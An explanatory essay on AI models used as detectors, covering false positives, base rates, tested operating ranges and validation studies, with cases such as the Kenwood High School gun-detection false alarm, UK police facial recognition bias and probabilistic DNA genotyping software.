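# AI Models as Detectors: The Tested Range and False Positives Outside It

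## What it means to use an AI model as a detector

An AI model serves as a detector when someone gives it an input, such as a scan, a photograph or an essay, and treats the output as a report on whether a target is present. The target may be a tumour, a wanted person's face or a passage written by a machine. Hospitals, police forces, schools and universities all use models in this way. Testers can measure how often a model makes mistakes, but the measured error rate applies only to the inputs and conditions of the test. On other inputs the rate may be several times higher, even though the outputs look just as confident.

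A false alarm at a Maryland school shows such a system in use. On the evening of 20 October 2025, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County was sitting outside with friends after football practice, eating crisps. At 7:04 p.m. Gun Detect, a program from the security company Omnilert that searches the school's camera footage for objects that look like firearms, raised an alert about the student. Omnilert's monitoring staff reviewed the alert and forwarded it, as Matthews reports in *What is Omnilalert?* (2026). By 7:06 two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police had looked at the images and cancelled the alert. The principal missed the cancellation notice, a state inspector general later found in a report that The Banner quotes. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, and the first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, according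 to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Four students allege in a lawsuit of November 2026 that officers arrived with guns drawn, ordered them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

Much of what went wrong that evening happened between people. The software's part was the mistaken alert at 7:04. To understand what kind of mistake it was, we need to know how a program produces an alert.

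### Scores and thresholds

The model gives each input a numerical score. Developers train it on many examples with known answers so that the score should be higher when the target is present. The vendor or the customer then picks a threshold, and the detector flags every input whose score exceeds it. Gun Detect, for example, estimates how likely it is that a weapon is present, and alerts that meet a set threshold go to the monitoring staff.

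Scores have no common unit. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* describes tests of two face-search products for British police, one at a threshold of 0.8 and the other at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981. A score given as a percentage is easier to mistake for a probability than a score like 3,052. The Kenwood students allege that the software put the probability of a firearm at 90%. Even if it did, nine in ten scenes with that score would not necessarily contain a firearm. To find the true proportion, someone would have to collect scenes like those the school's cameras record, select the ones that score about 90%, and count how many contain a firearm.

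The choice of threshold is a compromise because the scores of the two groups overlap. Some guns score low and some crisp packets score high, so a higher threshold removes false alarms but also misses more real targets. British police faced this trade-off with facial recognition. An officer submits a photograph, and the software returns the most similar faces in a database whose similarity scores clear a threshold, according to a report on one such product by NPL, Britain's National Physical Laboratory. After evidence of bias against women, Black people and people aged 40 and under, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the decision was reversed the following month, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied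 to use biased facial recognition technology*. The complaint is hard to assess on those figures alone, because they count potential matches whether or not they pointed to the right person.

### What a flag is worth

There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether an input contains the target and whether the detector flags it. A true positive is a flagged input that contains the target, and a false positive is a flagged input that does not. A miss, also called a false negative, is an input that contains the target but is not flagged. A true negative is an input that does not contain the target and is not flagged.

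Two rates summarise these outcomes. The true positive rate is the share of inputs with the target that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of inputs without the target that it flags. A teacher or police officer who receives a flag needs to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged inputs that contain the target. The two rates are not enough to calculate it, because it also depends on the prevalence, the share of all inputs that contain the target, which is not a property of the detector.

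Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector of machine-written text. Machines wrote 2% of the essays, and the detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. This gives the following counts.

| | Machine-written (200) | Human-written (9,800) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 98 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 |

The detector flags 278 essays, and 180 of those flags are right, or 65%. So a detector that wrongly flags only one human author in a hundred is still wrong about more than a third of the essays it flags. There is no contradiction here. The 1% is a share of the human-written essays, the 35% is a share of the flags, and human-written essays outnumber the others by 49 to 1. In general:

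positive predictive value = (true positive rate × prevalence) ÷ (true positive rate × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

If machines had written 20% of the essays, the same detector would have raised 1,800 correct flags and 80 false ones, so 96% of its flags would have been right. If machines had written about 1.1% of the essays, only half of its flags would have been right.

Suppose the prevalence is still 2%, but the essays are of a kind that nobody has tested the detector on, and its false positive rate for them is 6%. Even if the true positive rate stays at 90%, there would be 588 false flags and 180 correct ones, so only 23% of flags would be right. Each flag would look the same as before to the teacher who receives it. The university would see the total rise from 278 to 768, which should make it suspicious of the detector, but it could just as easily conclude that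 cheating had spread.

For guns in schools the prevalence is far lower than 2%, and the arithmetic is correspondingly harsher. Baltimore County has connected more than 7,000 cameras to the system. If software checked one image from each camera every minute for ten hours, it would process 4.2 million images a day, and a false positive rate of one in a million would still yield about four false alarms daily. (The choice of unit matters. A rate per image and a rate per minute of video are different numbers, and a buyer needs to know which one the vendor is quoting.)

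The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software initially flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. If both shares describe the same set of alerts, about 400 of every 10,000 initial flags reached the district, and fewer than four required notifying the police. Matthews points out that these findings do not quite support the claim by the students' lawyers that more than 99% of alerts were false positives, because some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert can be correct about the object and still give no reason to call the police. The police-notification figure therefore does not measure exactly how often the software was right about guns, but it does show how rarely an alert led to the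 kind of emergency for which the district bought the system.

### The operating regime

In the essay example, the false positive rate changed with the kind of input, and measurements show that this happens in practice. Biometric Update reports that the face-search product British police use on their national database, at its operational setting, returns a correct match in more than 99% of searches when the database holds one. Quinn reports in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that the product's false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rates for Asian and Black subjects were therefore at least 100 times the rate for white subjects. An average over all subjects would describe none of these groups well, and it would change with the mix of faces in the test.

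Stating a detector's error rate without saying where it holds is therefore misleading. A detector's operating regime is the range of inputs, settings and purposes for which someone has measured its error rates.

The settings include both the threshold and the sensors that supply the input. When San Jose, California, tried out Flock Safety's gunshot detector, the city could confirm gunfire behind only 50% of the alerts in the first four months. Another 34% were certainly false, set off by fireworks, construction noise or backfiring cars. After Flock recalibrated its sensors in July 2023, the confirmed share was 81% and the false share 7%, according to Northeastern University's *The mystery of AI gunshot detection accuracy is finally unraveling*. The earlier figures are therefore a poor guide to how the device performed after the change. Recalibration may not explain the whole improvement,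 because the confirmed share also depends on the prevalence of gunfire among loud noises, and would have risen if the city had fewer other loud noises. A count of alerts also can't show how many real shots the recalibrated sensors missed.

A detector's purpose determines what counts as the target and how many errors are tolerable. It is the least obvious part of the definition because the software computes the same score whatever anyone does with it. Omnilert has maintained that its system operated as designed at Kenwood because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. An alert that leads to a police call less than one time in a hundred may well be worth having as a prompt for someone to look at a picture, but it is plainly not grounds for sending armed officers. On paper, the district's procedure reflected this difference, since safety staff decided whether to call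 the police and principals received alerts only for awareness. When the principal passed the alert on, a request for review became a report of a weapon, a use that no measurement supported.

The maker of a clinical thermometer states something similar on the data sheet. The sheet might give a range of 35 to 42 degrees and an error of a tenth of a degree, which the maker vouches for only within that range. In water at 60 degrees, the thermometer may still display a number, but it could be off by more. But a thermometer's range lies along a single scale, and the user usually has some idea where a reading should fall. Kinds of input have no such scale, so a teacher cannot tell from an essay how far it is from the essays in the test.

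Inputs can also move outside the tested range even if nobody changes the software. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to test a detector and the data it receives in use. It can happen when a school moves its cameras outdoors or students start writing in a new genre. An out-of-distribution input is a single input of a kind not represented in the data used to build and test the detector. A change in prevalence alone is a mild form of shift because it can change the positive predictive value without changing either error rate. The jump from 1% to 6% in the essay example is worse because the error rates themselves have changed, and the university will not find out unless it tests the detector again.

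It is hard to say whether the Kenwood scene lay outside Gun Detect's regime. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* reports that a spokesperson for Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way the student was holding it. The inspector general pointed to the movement, position and angle of the student's hand, and wrote that the bag by itself had not set off the alert. Both explanations describe an awkward scene, but neither gives a false positive rate for scenes of that sort. A detector also raises false alarms inside its regime. A false positive rate of 1% means one false alarm for every hundred inputs without the target, so a single false alarm does not prove that the scene was outside the tested range.

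A detector can also miss things when it is used outside its tested range. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student at Antioch High School in Nashville, where the district had installed the same product, and the software raised no alert about the gunman. Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* reports that district officials said the shooter was too far from the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible. According to WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, the company has since said that the software ran on about a quarter of the school's cameras and that the only one in the cafeteria pointed at another part of the room. If the company is right, the model made no error, since it never received an image with the gun in it. If the district is right, the gun may have been in view but too far away for the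 software to detect, which would be a miss outside the operating regime. A wounded student is suing Omnilert, in part for failing to disclose limits of camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility, which are in effect the product's operating regime.

A false positive is a mistaken verdict, whereas an artifact is a feature of the output that comes from the instrument and not from the thing measured. Nobody has reported an artifact at Kenwood. The camera recorded a real hand holding a real object, and the software's verdict about it was wrong. Suppose the software had first sharpened a blurred frame and added a gun barrel that was never there. The barrel would be an artifact even if no detector ever processed the picture. It would also be harder to catch. Three officials were able to overrule the actual alert within two minutes because the image still showed what the camera had recorded,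 but if they had zoomed in on the sharpened frame to check, they would have seen a gun.

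## Whether a trained model can be trusted as a physical instrument is

A thermometer's data sheet can be trusted because physicists know why mercury rises in a tube, many laboratories have repeated the measurements, and other kinds of thermometer give the same readings. Philosophers of science disagree about whether a trained model has comparable support. Their disagreement matters for the operating regime because it concerns how much test results can tell us about inputs that were not in the test.

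### The comparison with spectroscopy

Mitchell (2019), in *Instrumental Perspectivism*, argues that scientists should judge AI by the norms they already apply to instruments. The main example is nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy, which is used to locate the atoms in a protein. A chemist puts a protein solution in a strong magnetic field, which aligns the nuclei of its hydrogen atoms, and then knocks them out of line with a radio pulse. As the nuclei return, they emit radio waves, and neighbouring atoms shift the signal slightly. The chemist uses these signals to infer the distances and angles between atoms, and then the shape of the molecule, which nobody can check by looking at the atoms directly.

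Chemists believe the instrument's result anyway, for three reasons. They have a theory of how the instrument works, including how magnetic fields act on nuclei. Other laboratories get the same result with the same procedure. Instruments that work on different principles also give the same result.

These grounds took decades to assemble. A 1936 attempt with lithium compounds gave no measurable signal, and a 1941 report of a signal from water did not replicate reliably. In 1946 Felix Bloch's laboratory at Stanford and Edward Purcell's at Harvard both succeeded. For proteins, the turning point came in 1970, when Kurt Wüthrich showed that NMR on dissolved proteins and X-ray studies of crystallised ones could yield similar structures. The agreement mattered because the two methods have different sources of error.

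Mitchell thinks all three norms carry over. The theory of the instrument would be an account of which learning methods suit which kinds of problem. AI researchers already accept replication as a norm, since they spoke of a crisis when they could not reproduce a benchmark's results. Mitchell defends the norms without vouching for any particular model, so the argument could hold even if most models fail to meet them.

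Agreement between models can be weaker evidence than it seems. Two gun detectors trained on overlapping sets of pictures may well make the same mistakes, so if both mistake a crisp packet for a gun, the second alert would add little to the first. A metal detector would be a better check because it responds to metal rather than to how an object looks.

Providing a theory of the instrument is harder for a trained model. Researchers can use NMR to decide between two proposed structures for a protein because, as Mitchell points out, its theory concerns atomic nuclei in general and favours neither structure. A gun detector's standard for what counts as a gun comes from pictures people labelled as guns. A theory of the learning method explains how training adjusted the model, but not what the trained model responds to.

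### Duede's argument

Duede (2022) concludes in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that the usual grounds for trusting instruments do not apply to deep learning models, which are networks of many layers of simple calculations with settings learned in training.

1. A record of correct outputs is not enough to justify the belief that a device is reliable. Its users also need to know the conditions under which it works and fails.
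2. Users of a physical instrument can know this because a physical process links the instrument to the thing it detects, and experiment or theory has established the limits of that process.
3. Users of a simulation can know it because they know which principles the program applies and where those principles hold.
4. A deep learning model's output does not come from a physical process of that kind. It is a mathematical function of the input.
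5. Nobody knows what general principles, if any, the function applies.
6. Therefore the grounds that support trust in instruments do not support trust in deep learning models.

In a Geiger counter, Duede's example of a physical instrument, an electric field runs across a tube of inert gas. A particle of radiation knocks an electron loose, that electron frees others, and the cascade produces a charge large enough to measure. As long as the voltage is high enough, radiation passing through the tube will produce the charge, whatever the user knows or believes. A simulation of a double pendulum has no such physical link to real pendulums. Its users trust it because they know the equations of motion and how to approximate their solutions, and could in principle do the calculation by hand.

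With enough patience, a person could do a deep learning model's arithmetic by hand. Each step would be simple, and the last would give a score, but the person still wouldn't know why those particular settings pick out guns or when they would stop doing so.

*Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, explains what a good test record shows about a detector. If the test cases are a random sample from some population, and the developers did not use them to choose the model, then the success rate in a large test will probably be close to the success rate on further cases from that population. With 10,000 test cases, the chance that the two rates differ by two percentage points or more is below one in a thousand. The guarantee does not extend to any other population, so a good record alone is not enough to show that a detector can be trusted.

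Duede adds that real data often have a long tail of events that are individually rare but fairly common taken together, so even a large test will miss many of them. Models with equal test scores can also behave differently in use, a problem known as underspecification, so a buyer cannot tell them apart by score.

The claim that nobody knows a model's principles is the one most likely to go out of date. Duede objected in 2022 that interpretability methods showed how a model responds to one input and small variations on it, but didn't yield a general rule whose limits anyone could check. Better methods might yield one. Some philosophers also think the claim rests on too high a standard. Grote and colleagues note that Sullivan has argued elsewhere that one can assess such models much as one assesses simulations.

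Duede also rejects trusting a model as one trusts an expert. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because there is a proof that other mathematicians can check. If a model has reasons for its outputs, nobody can inspect them that way.

### What early telescopes show

One of Duede's own examples is hard to reconcile with such a strict standard. Seventeenth-century astronomers did not know how their lenses magnified, and the optics of the day could not properly explain refraction, but Galileo kept improving his telescopes. Alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before anyone had the concept of pH. These people seem to have had a record of success with their instruments, even though they had no adequate theory of them.

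Duede replies that the telescope's glass worked whether or not anyone understood it. Once careful tests have established the conditions under which a physical instrument behaves consistently, its behavior under those conditions doesn't depend on the user. Mercury, for example, always expands at the same rate when heated. But a trained model is also consistent once its developers stop changing it. It will normally give the same picture the same score twice, so consistency can't be the difference between the telescope and the model.

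Early astronomers could check a telescope's view of a distant tower by walking to the tower, but they had no direct way to check its view of Jupiter's moons. To believe in the moons, they had to assume that glass bends light from a planet as it bends light from a tower. That assumption was reasonable even without a theory of refraction, because physical processes tend to work the same way for some distance beyond the tested range. When they change, the user can often see it, as when the mercury in a thermometer freezes at about −39 °C and the column stops moving.

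Trained models have no counterpart to the law of refraction. Training fits a model to its examples but does little to constrain its behaviour on other inputs. Suppose a vendor has tested a gun detector in school corridors, and a school then points a camera at a football field at dusk. The vendor has no such law to support a claim that the error rates will stay the same.

Duede's standard therefore seems too strict inside the tested range and about right outside it. Testing gave astronomers good reason to trust the view of the tower, and it can give a hospital good reason to trust a detector's measured error rates on scans like those in the test. Duede could still object that nobody knows which scans count as similar. A tester might sort scans by patient age and scanner make while the model responds to a feature the tester never noticed. That objection is serious, and it comes from the way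 such models acquire their behaviour.

### Training as part of the measurement

Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, describes AI models as measurement instruments that learn. In the classical account of measurement, designers fix the relation between signal and reading in advance, on physical grounds, and calibration corrects the remaining error. In a learned instrument, training determines that relation. The measuring procedure then includes the choice of training data, the labels and the penalties that developers set for different mistakes, and the user often has no access to these.

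Replica weapons accounted for some of the alerts in Baltimore County. Anyone who labels pictures for a gun detector has to decide whether a replica counts as a gun, and that decision helps determine what an alert means. If two vendors decide differently, their products will measure different things even though both are sold as gun detectors.

The usual checks are then less informative. Calibration on one dataset may not show how the model performs on others. Replication becomes hard to interpret because two nominally identical systems may differ in their training data or in a later update. A confidence score is a poor substitute because a single number can combine input noise, flaws in the model, and a mismatch between the model and its setting. Žliobaitė warns that when conditions change subtly, the outputs may look as reliable as before even though there is less reason to rely on them.

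The argument is conceptual, and Žliobaitė does not measure how large these effects are. It may also overstate the contrast with older instruments. Mitchell stresses that theory enters an NMR experiment at every stage, from the design of the apparatus to the preparation of the sample. Andrews (2025) argues that machine learning, too, must rely on conceptual or theoretical resources before it can infer anything. Perhaps the remaining difference is that physicists can list most of the assumptions behind an NMR reading and argue about them one at a time, whereas many of a detector's assumptions are spread across a huge collection of labelled examples.

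### Reliability without transparency

Duede concludes that trust in models needs grounds of a new kind, not that it is always unjustified. Grote and colleagues object that Duede doesn't specify those grounds, apart from better interpretability tools. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, offers one candidate, computational reliabilism, which does not require anyone to see inside the model.

On this view, a person is justified in believing an output if it came from a reliable system, meaning one that would give mostly correct outputs across an appropriate range of cases. Evidence of reliability comes from what Durán calls reliability indicators. These can be technical, such as validation results and error rates; scientific, such as whether subject experts helped to define the target; or social, such as whether other researchers have debated the results and tried to replicate them. Durán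 compares this with the microscope, which people trust partly because of the laws of optics, partly because of the user's skill, and partly because a community can judge what the user reports.

A high test score is only one indicator among several. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.954, which means it would rank a randomly chosen photograph of a criminal above a randomly chosen one of a non-criminal about 95% of the time. Durán misreads this figure as the share of faces the network classified correctly. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, roughly what guessing would give, so the original network had evidently found some regularity in the photographs.

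Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and Wu and Zhang built no account of it into their network. Durán concludes that they were not justified in calling anyone a criminal based on a face, however accurate the classifier was. A detector used for the wrong purpose can fail in this way even on photographs exactly like those in the test.

Whether a model can be trusted on inputs unlike those in its test depends largely on what counts as "an appropriate range of cases". *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes a face recognition system whose reliability rests on well-lit photographs of uncovered faces. If it is used on people in surgical masks, the old indicators of reliability are no longer adequate. The paper also discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Engineers had reused guidance software that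 worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity figure exceeded 32,767, the largest number the software could store in the space allotted to it.

Engineers could read every line of the Ariane 5 program, but they still used it outside its range without adequate checks, so transparency alone does not prevent this mistake. Transparency did help afterwards, since investigators could trace the failure to a single conversion between number formats. They could hardly have done that with a trained network.

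Durán also responds to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argued that one egregious error, such as placing an innocent person at a crime scene, can be reason to withdraw trust even if it barely changes the error rate. Durán proposes running the system again under similar conditions. If the error recurs, it is probably systematic, and if it does not, it may have been bad luck. This test is weak for most detectors because a fixed model will repeat its mistake on the same photograph every time. Taking new photographs of the same person and counting how often the mistake recurs would be more informative.

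More generally, the indicators may assume a field with settled standards. Grote and colleagues point out that models often disrupt the standards of the fields that adopt them. Judges, for example, disagree about how far to rely on algorithmic estimates of risk, so computational reliabilism may presuppose the guidance it is meant to supply. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that nobody can assess reliability without considering who uses the system and what is ethically at stake. Durán accepts that there is not yet a complete answer to how the indicators should be weighed against one another. A head teacher who had an excellent validation report but no evidence that subject experts were involved could not use the theory to decide whether to act on a flag.

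### Inside and outside the tested range

Applied to detectors, the four positions have these consequences.

| | Inside the tested range | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell | Rely on the detector if a theory supports its method and its results replicate and agree with other instruments | Repeat those checks under the new conditions |
| Duede | Treat a good test record as insufficient until something else supports it | Withhold trust, because nobody knows where the model fails |
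| Žliobaitė | Rely on the measured rates only with some knowledge of the training data and modelling choices | Expect outputs that look normal and may be systematically wrong |
| Durán | Rely on the detector if the indicators support it for that purpose | Treat the old indicators as inadequate until someone has renewed them |

Outside the tested range, there is little practical disagreement, because the old error rates don't carry over by themselves on any of these views. Inside it, the telescope example supports Durán's view over Duede's, provided the test matched the purpose as well as the inputs.

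The dispute also matters less when someone can check an output without relying on the model. Duede accepts that opacity then does not affect whether we should believe the output. In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán gives the example of baricitinib, an arthritis drug that researchers using a system from the company BenevolentAI identified as a possible treatment for COVID-19. They could compare the suggestion with what biologists knew about how the virus enters cells. Other doctors warned that the drug might weaken patients' defences against viruses, and laboratory tests followed.

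Some detectors' results are much easier to check than others. The officials at Kenwood only had to look at the picture. A doctor can follow up a flagged scan with a biopsy, though this places some burden on the patient. DNA may settle a doubtful face match, but Durán observes that algorithms carry more weight in deciding guilt when there is no DNA evidence. A flagged essay is the hardest of these to check. If the student kept no drafts and can't talk through the work, a teacher can rarely tell who wrote the essay by rereading it, and a second detector adds little if it learned from similar texts.

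## How testing fixes the range in which error rates hold

A detector's error rates come from a validation study, in which testers run the finished detector on cases whose answers they know and count its mistakes. Their choice of cases sets the range in which those rates hold. Testers make most of the important decisions before they start counting, and a summary that gives only an error rate leaves those decisions out.

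### From the target to the error rate

Testers have to decide what counts as the target, including in awkward cases, and the rates they measure apply only to that target. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) studied how often AI search engines such as ChatGPT and Copilot cite web pages that AI wrote. They first checked two commercial text detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. One check used 105 articles from seven websites that journalists and experts had identified as publishing AI-written material. Pangram labelled 58 of the articles AI-written, 17 mixed and 30 human-written. If only the label "AI-written" counts as a detection, Pangram's true positive rate was 55%. Allaham and Diakopoulos also counted 14 of the mixed articles, whose scores leaned towards AI, which raises the rate to 69%.

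Testers also need to know whether AI or a person wrote each article, because a wrong label in the test set looks exactly like a mistake by the detector. Allaham and Diakopoulos assumed that AI wrote all 105 of these articles, which they call reasonable but could not confirm. On that assumption, Pangram missed 33 articles, or 31%. If people in fact wrote 20 of those 33, it missed only 13 out of 85, or 15%.

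The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test without this problem, conducted on the face-search software that British police use on their national database. The testers photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, so they knew who was in every picture. They searched for each volunteer in a database of about 180,000 police custody photographs. To measure the true positive rate, they added a photograph of the volunteer to the database and checked whether the software returned it. To measure the false positive rate, they removed that photograph, so any face the software returned had to be someone else's. Such a search is a known negative, an input certain not to contain the target.

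The next step is sampling, which determines the inputs the results apply to. A random sample of real police searches would have been ideal, but nobody would have known the true answers. The laboratory used custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures like those an officer might take, ordinary camera pictures and selfies. All had to be in focus, with the whole face visible and the eyes open. The police work with rougher pictures. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), these typically come from CCTV, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media. The laboratory's error rates do not cover some of the searches police run. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, reports that inspectors found users searching with blurred pictures and with pictures of several faces.

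Someone then has to set the threshold, using a set of cases with known answers called a calibration set. The same cases cannot also be used to measure the error rate. Suppose a school has 100 human-written essays and sets its threshold just above the highest score among them. The detector will flag none of the 100, but only because of how the school chose the threshold. If one more essay arrives from the same source, each of the 101 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one has a 1 in 101 chance of exceeding the threshold. The school should therefore expect a false positive rate of about 1% on new essays from that source, even though the rate on the original 100 was zero.

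For this reason, testers measure the error rates on fresh cases. The National Physical Laboratory found no false positives at a threshold of 0.9. A police force that chose 0.9 because of that result would be in the same position as the school and need new photographs to find out its real rate. Reusing a test for many products creates a milder version of the problem. The laboratory has run several companies' software on the same set of images, which the Metropolitan Police collected in 2022. If the police use those results to buy whichever product does best, its score will probably overstate its accuracy slightly. Grother (2026) notes in *Face Recognition* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs large public tests of face recognition, keeps its test photographs away from developers. That stops developers from tuning their software to the photographs, but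 buyers can still choose a product that scored best partly by luck.

The way testers handle failures also affects the measured error rates. When the face-search software gave an odd result, such as failing to find the eyes, the testers could mark the eyes by hand and repeat the search. They did this for only 28 pictures, and police operators have the same option, but the published rates describe the software as used by a careful operator.

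### What a sample can support

Allaham and Diakopoulos also tested their two detectors on 200 human-written and 200 AI-written texts. They report that Pangram and GPTZero had 100% accuracy on human-written and AI-written texts "respectively". It is unclear from this wording whether each detector had a perfect score on both sets, but either way Pangram flagged none of the 200 human-written texts.

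A count of zero does not mean a rate of zero. Call the true false positive rate p. If the texts are independent of one another, the chance that the detector flags none of n human-written texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a true rate of 5% and 200 texts, that chance is about 1 in 30,000, so we can safely rule out 5%. For a true rate of 0.5% it is about 37%, so we can't rule that out at all. By convention, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing no false positives falls to 5%:

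(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

For 200 texts, the bound is 3/200, or 1.5%. The detectors' makers quote a rate of roughly 1 in 10,000. That may well be true, but a tester would need about 30,000 human-written texts with no false flags to support it.

The test on 200 texts is compatible with both rates, but the difference between them matters a great deal to anyone acting on a flag. In the earlier example, a university has 10,000 essays, 2% of them written by machines, and a detector that catches 90% of those. At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the university can expect about one false flag alongside 180 correct ones. At 1.5%, it can expect 147 false flags, and only 55% of its flags would be right.

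Allaham and Diakopoulos ran Pangram on 19,154 web pages that the search engines had cited, and it flagged 3,056 of them, about 16%, as AI-written. Even if people had written every page, a false positive rate of 1.5%, the upper bound that the 3/n rule gives for a sample of 200, would have produced only about 287 flags. Bad luck in that sample therefore cannot explain the result. A mismatch between the test and the web might explain more of it. The 200 texts were research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles, whereas the cited pages came from more than 6,000 websites. The bound applies only to text like that in the sample, and not to a government notice or a manufacturer's page on vitamin supplements.

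The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, which they often aren't. The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, but the photographs came from only 401 volunteers, with about ten each. If one picture of a woman resembles a stranger in the database, her other pictures probably do too. At a threshold of 0.9, the searches produced no false positives. If the searches are independent, that gives an upper bound of 0.08% on the false positive rate. If all of a person's pictures succeed or fail together, only the 401 people count and the bound is 0.75%. The correct bound is between these two, so the one based on 3,914 searches is too low.

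A later test of live face recognition, in which software compares passers-by with a watchlist, shows how strong this clustering can be. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used volunteers who walked past police cameras about ten times each, nearly 4,000 walks in total. At a threshold of 55, seven walks set off a false alert, and three people accounted for all seven.

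### How conditions multiply

An average over all cases can hide a group with a much higher error rate, so good studies report results by condition. But the number of combinations grows quickly as conditions are added. The face-search test recorded three ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands, which makes 24 combinations. Excluding 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity, there were 377 volunteers, or about 16 per combination. Including the four types of photograph makes 96 combinations. The laboratory sensibly reported ethnicity and sex together and age separately, which left between 45 and 86 people in each of the six combinations of ethnicity and sex.

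Biometric Update reports that the algorithm intended to replace the current one had no false positives in any group, and found everyone who was in the database, over a range of thresholds. The smallest group of volunteers was 45 Asian men. The upper bound on their false positive rate is nearly 7% if each man counts once, and about 0.7% if each of his photographs counts separately. Groups this small can reveal a large problem but can't rule out a moderate one. The algorithm did very well on clear photographs, but because it made no mistakes, the test can't show the conditions under which it would start to make them.

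Testers need to measure conditions in combination, because the error rates for each condition alone may not predict the combined rate. In the face-search data, at a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, so being female appears to raise the risk. Among Black subjects the gap was much wider, at 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. Testers could not have worked out that 9.9% from the separate rates for women and for Black people. Among Asian subjects, men had the higher rate, 5.3% against 3.0% for women, though that difference could be chance.

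Testers can rarely fill every cell. Five conditions, such as lighting, distance, head angle, camera and age, with three levels each, make 3⁵ = 243 cells. To support a false positive rate of 1% in each, a tester needs 300 known negatives per cell with no false positives, or 72,900 negatives in all, and would still have tested only three kinds of lighting. Testers therefore fill the cells they think matter and leave the rest empty. The detector may still work in the empty cells, but nobody has measured whether it does.

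### The dispute over DNA mixtures

Forensic scientists have argued for a decade about empty cells of this kind. A gun or a door handle often carries DNA from several people. An analyst examines about 20 places on the genome where a short stretch of DNA repeats, and the number of repeats varies from person to person. The result is a chart with a peak for each length present. The chart is easy to read when the DNA comes from one person, but with four people the peaks overlap, the copying process adds small false ones, and somebody who left very little DNA may have no visible peak at some places.

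Laboratories interpret such charts with software for what they call probabilistic genotyping. It is a statistical model and not a trained network. Its developers wrote down equations for how high each peak should be, how often a peak goes missing and how often a false one appears. For a given suspect the software calculates a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the chart if the suspect contributed) ÷ (probability of the chart if an unknown person contributed instead)

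A high ratio for someone who did not contribute is a false positive. If the equations are right, such errors must be rare. When the suspect did not contribute, the average ratio over all possible charts, each weighted by its probability, is 1. This is because the weights cancel the denominators, and the numerators sum to 1 over all charts. With an average of 1, at most one non-contributor in a million can get a ratio of a million or more.

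In September 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed the evidence that the software works in practice. It accepted some of the programs, but only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA and the total amount exceeded the method's minimum. The council found little published testing outside that range, and the developers had done most of it. Days earlier a New York judge had excluded results from one program, STRmix, from a murder trial in which STRmix and its rival TrueAllele disagreed about a trace that made up about 1% of a sample, well below the 20% minimum.

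The developers of the two programs gave the council different answers. Mark Perlin, whose company makes TrueAllele, argued that such testing was unnecessary because the mathematics of the likelihood ratio could not wrongly implicate anyone. His group had already published a study of mixtures of up to five people. John Buckleton, one of the developers of STRmix, agreed that the software needed testing on different kinds of mixture. The council rejected Perlin's argument in an addendum of January 2017. It replied that the likelihood ratio is sound mathematics, but that the software has to make assumptions about DNA profiles to calculate one, and only experiments can show whether those assumptions hold.

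The council was right, because the one-in-a-million guarantee above depends on the equations being right, and they are most likely to be a little wrong for a mixture with a very faint contributor. This also bears on Duede's view that people can trust a simulation because they know which principles it applies and where those hold. The developers of this software knew all its principles, since they had written them down, but they still had to measure where the principles held.

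In 2018 the STRmix developers and 31 laboratories published a pooled study, with "response to PCAST" in its title, covering 2,825 mixtures of three to six people. The ratios for contributors and non-contributors moved closer together as the number of contributors rose or when a person contributed very little DNA. The software became less informative in these cases, which is far safer than giving high ratios to the wrong people. In 2020 Perlin's company published a validation study of TrueAllele on mixtures of up to ten people.

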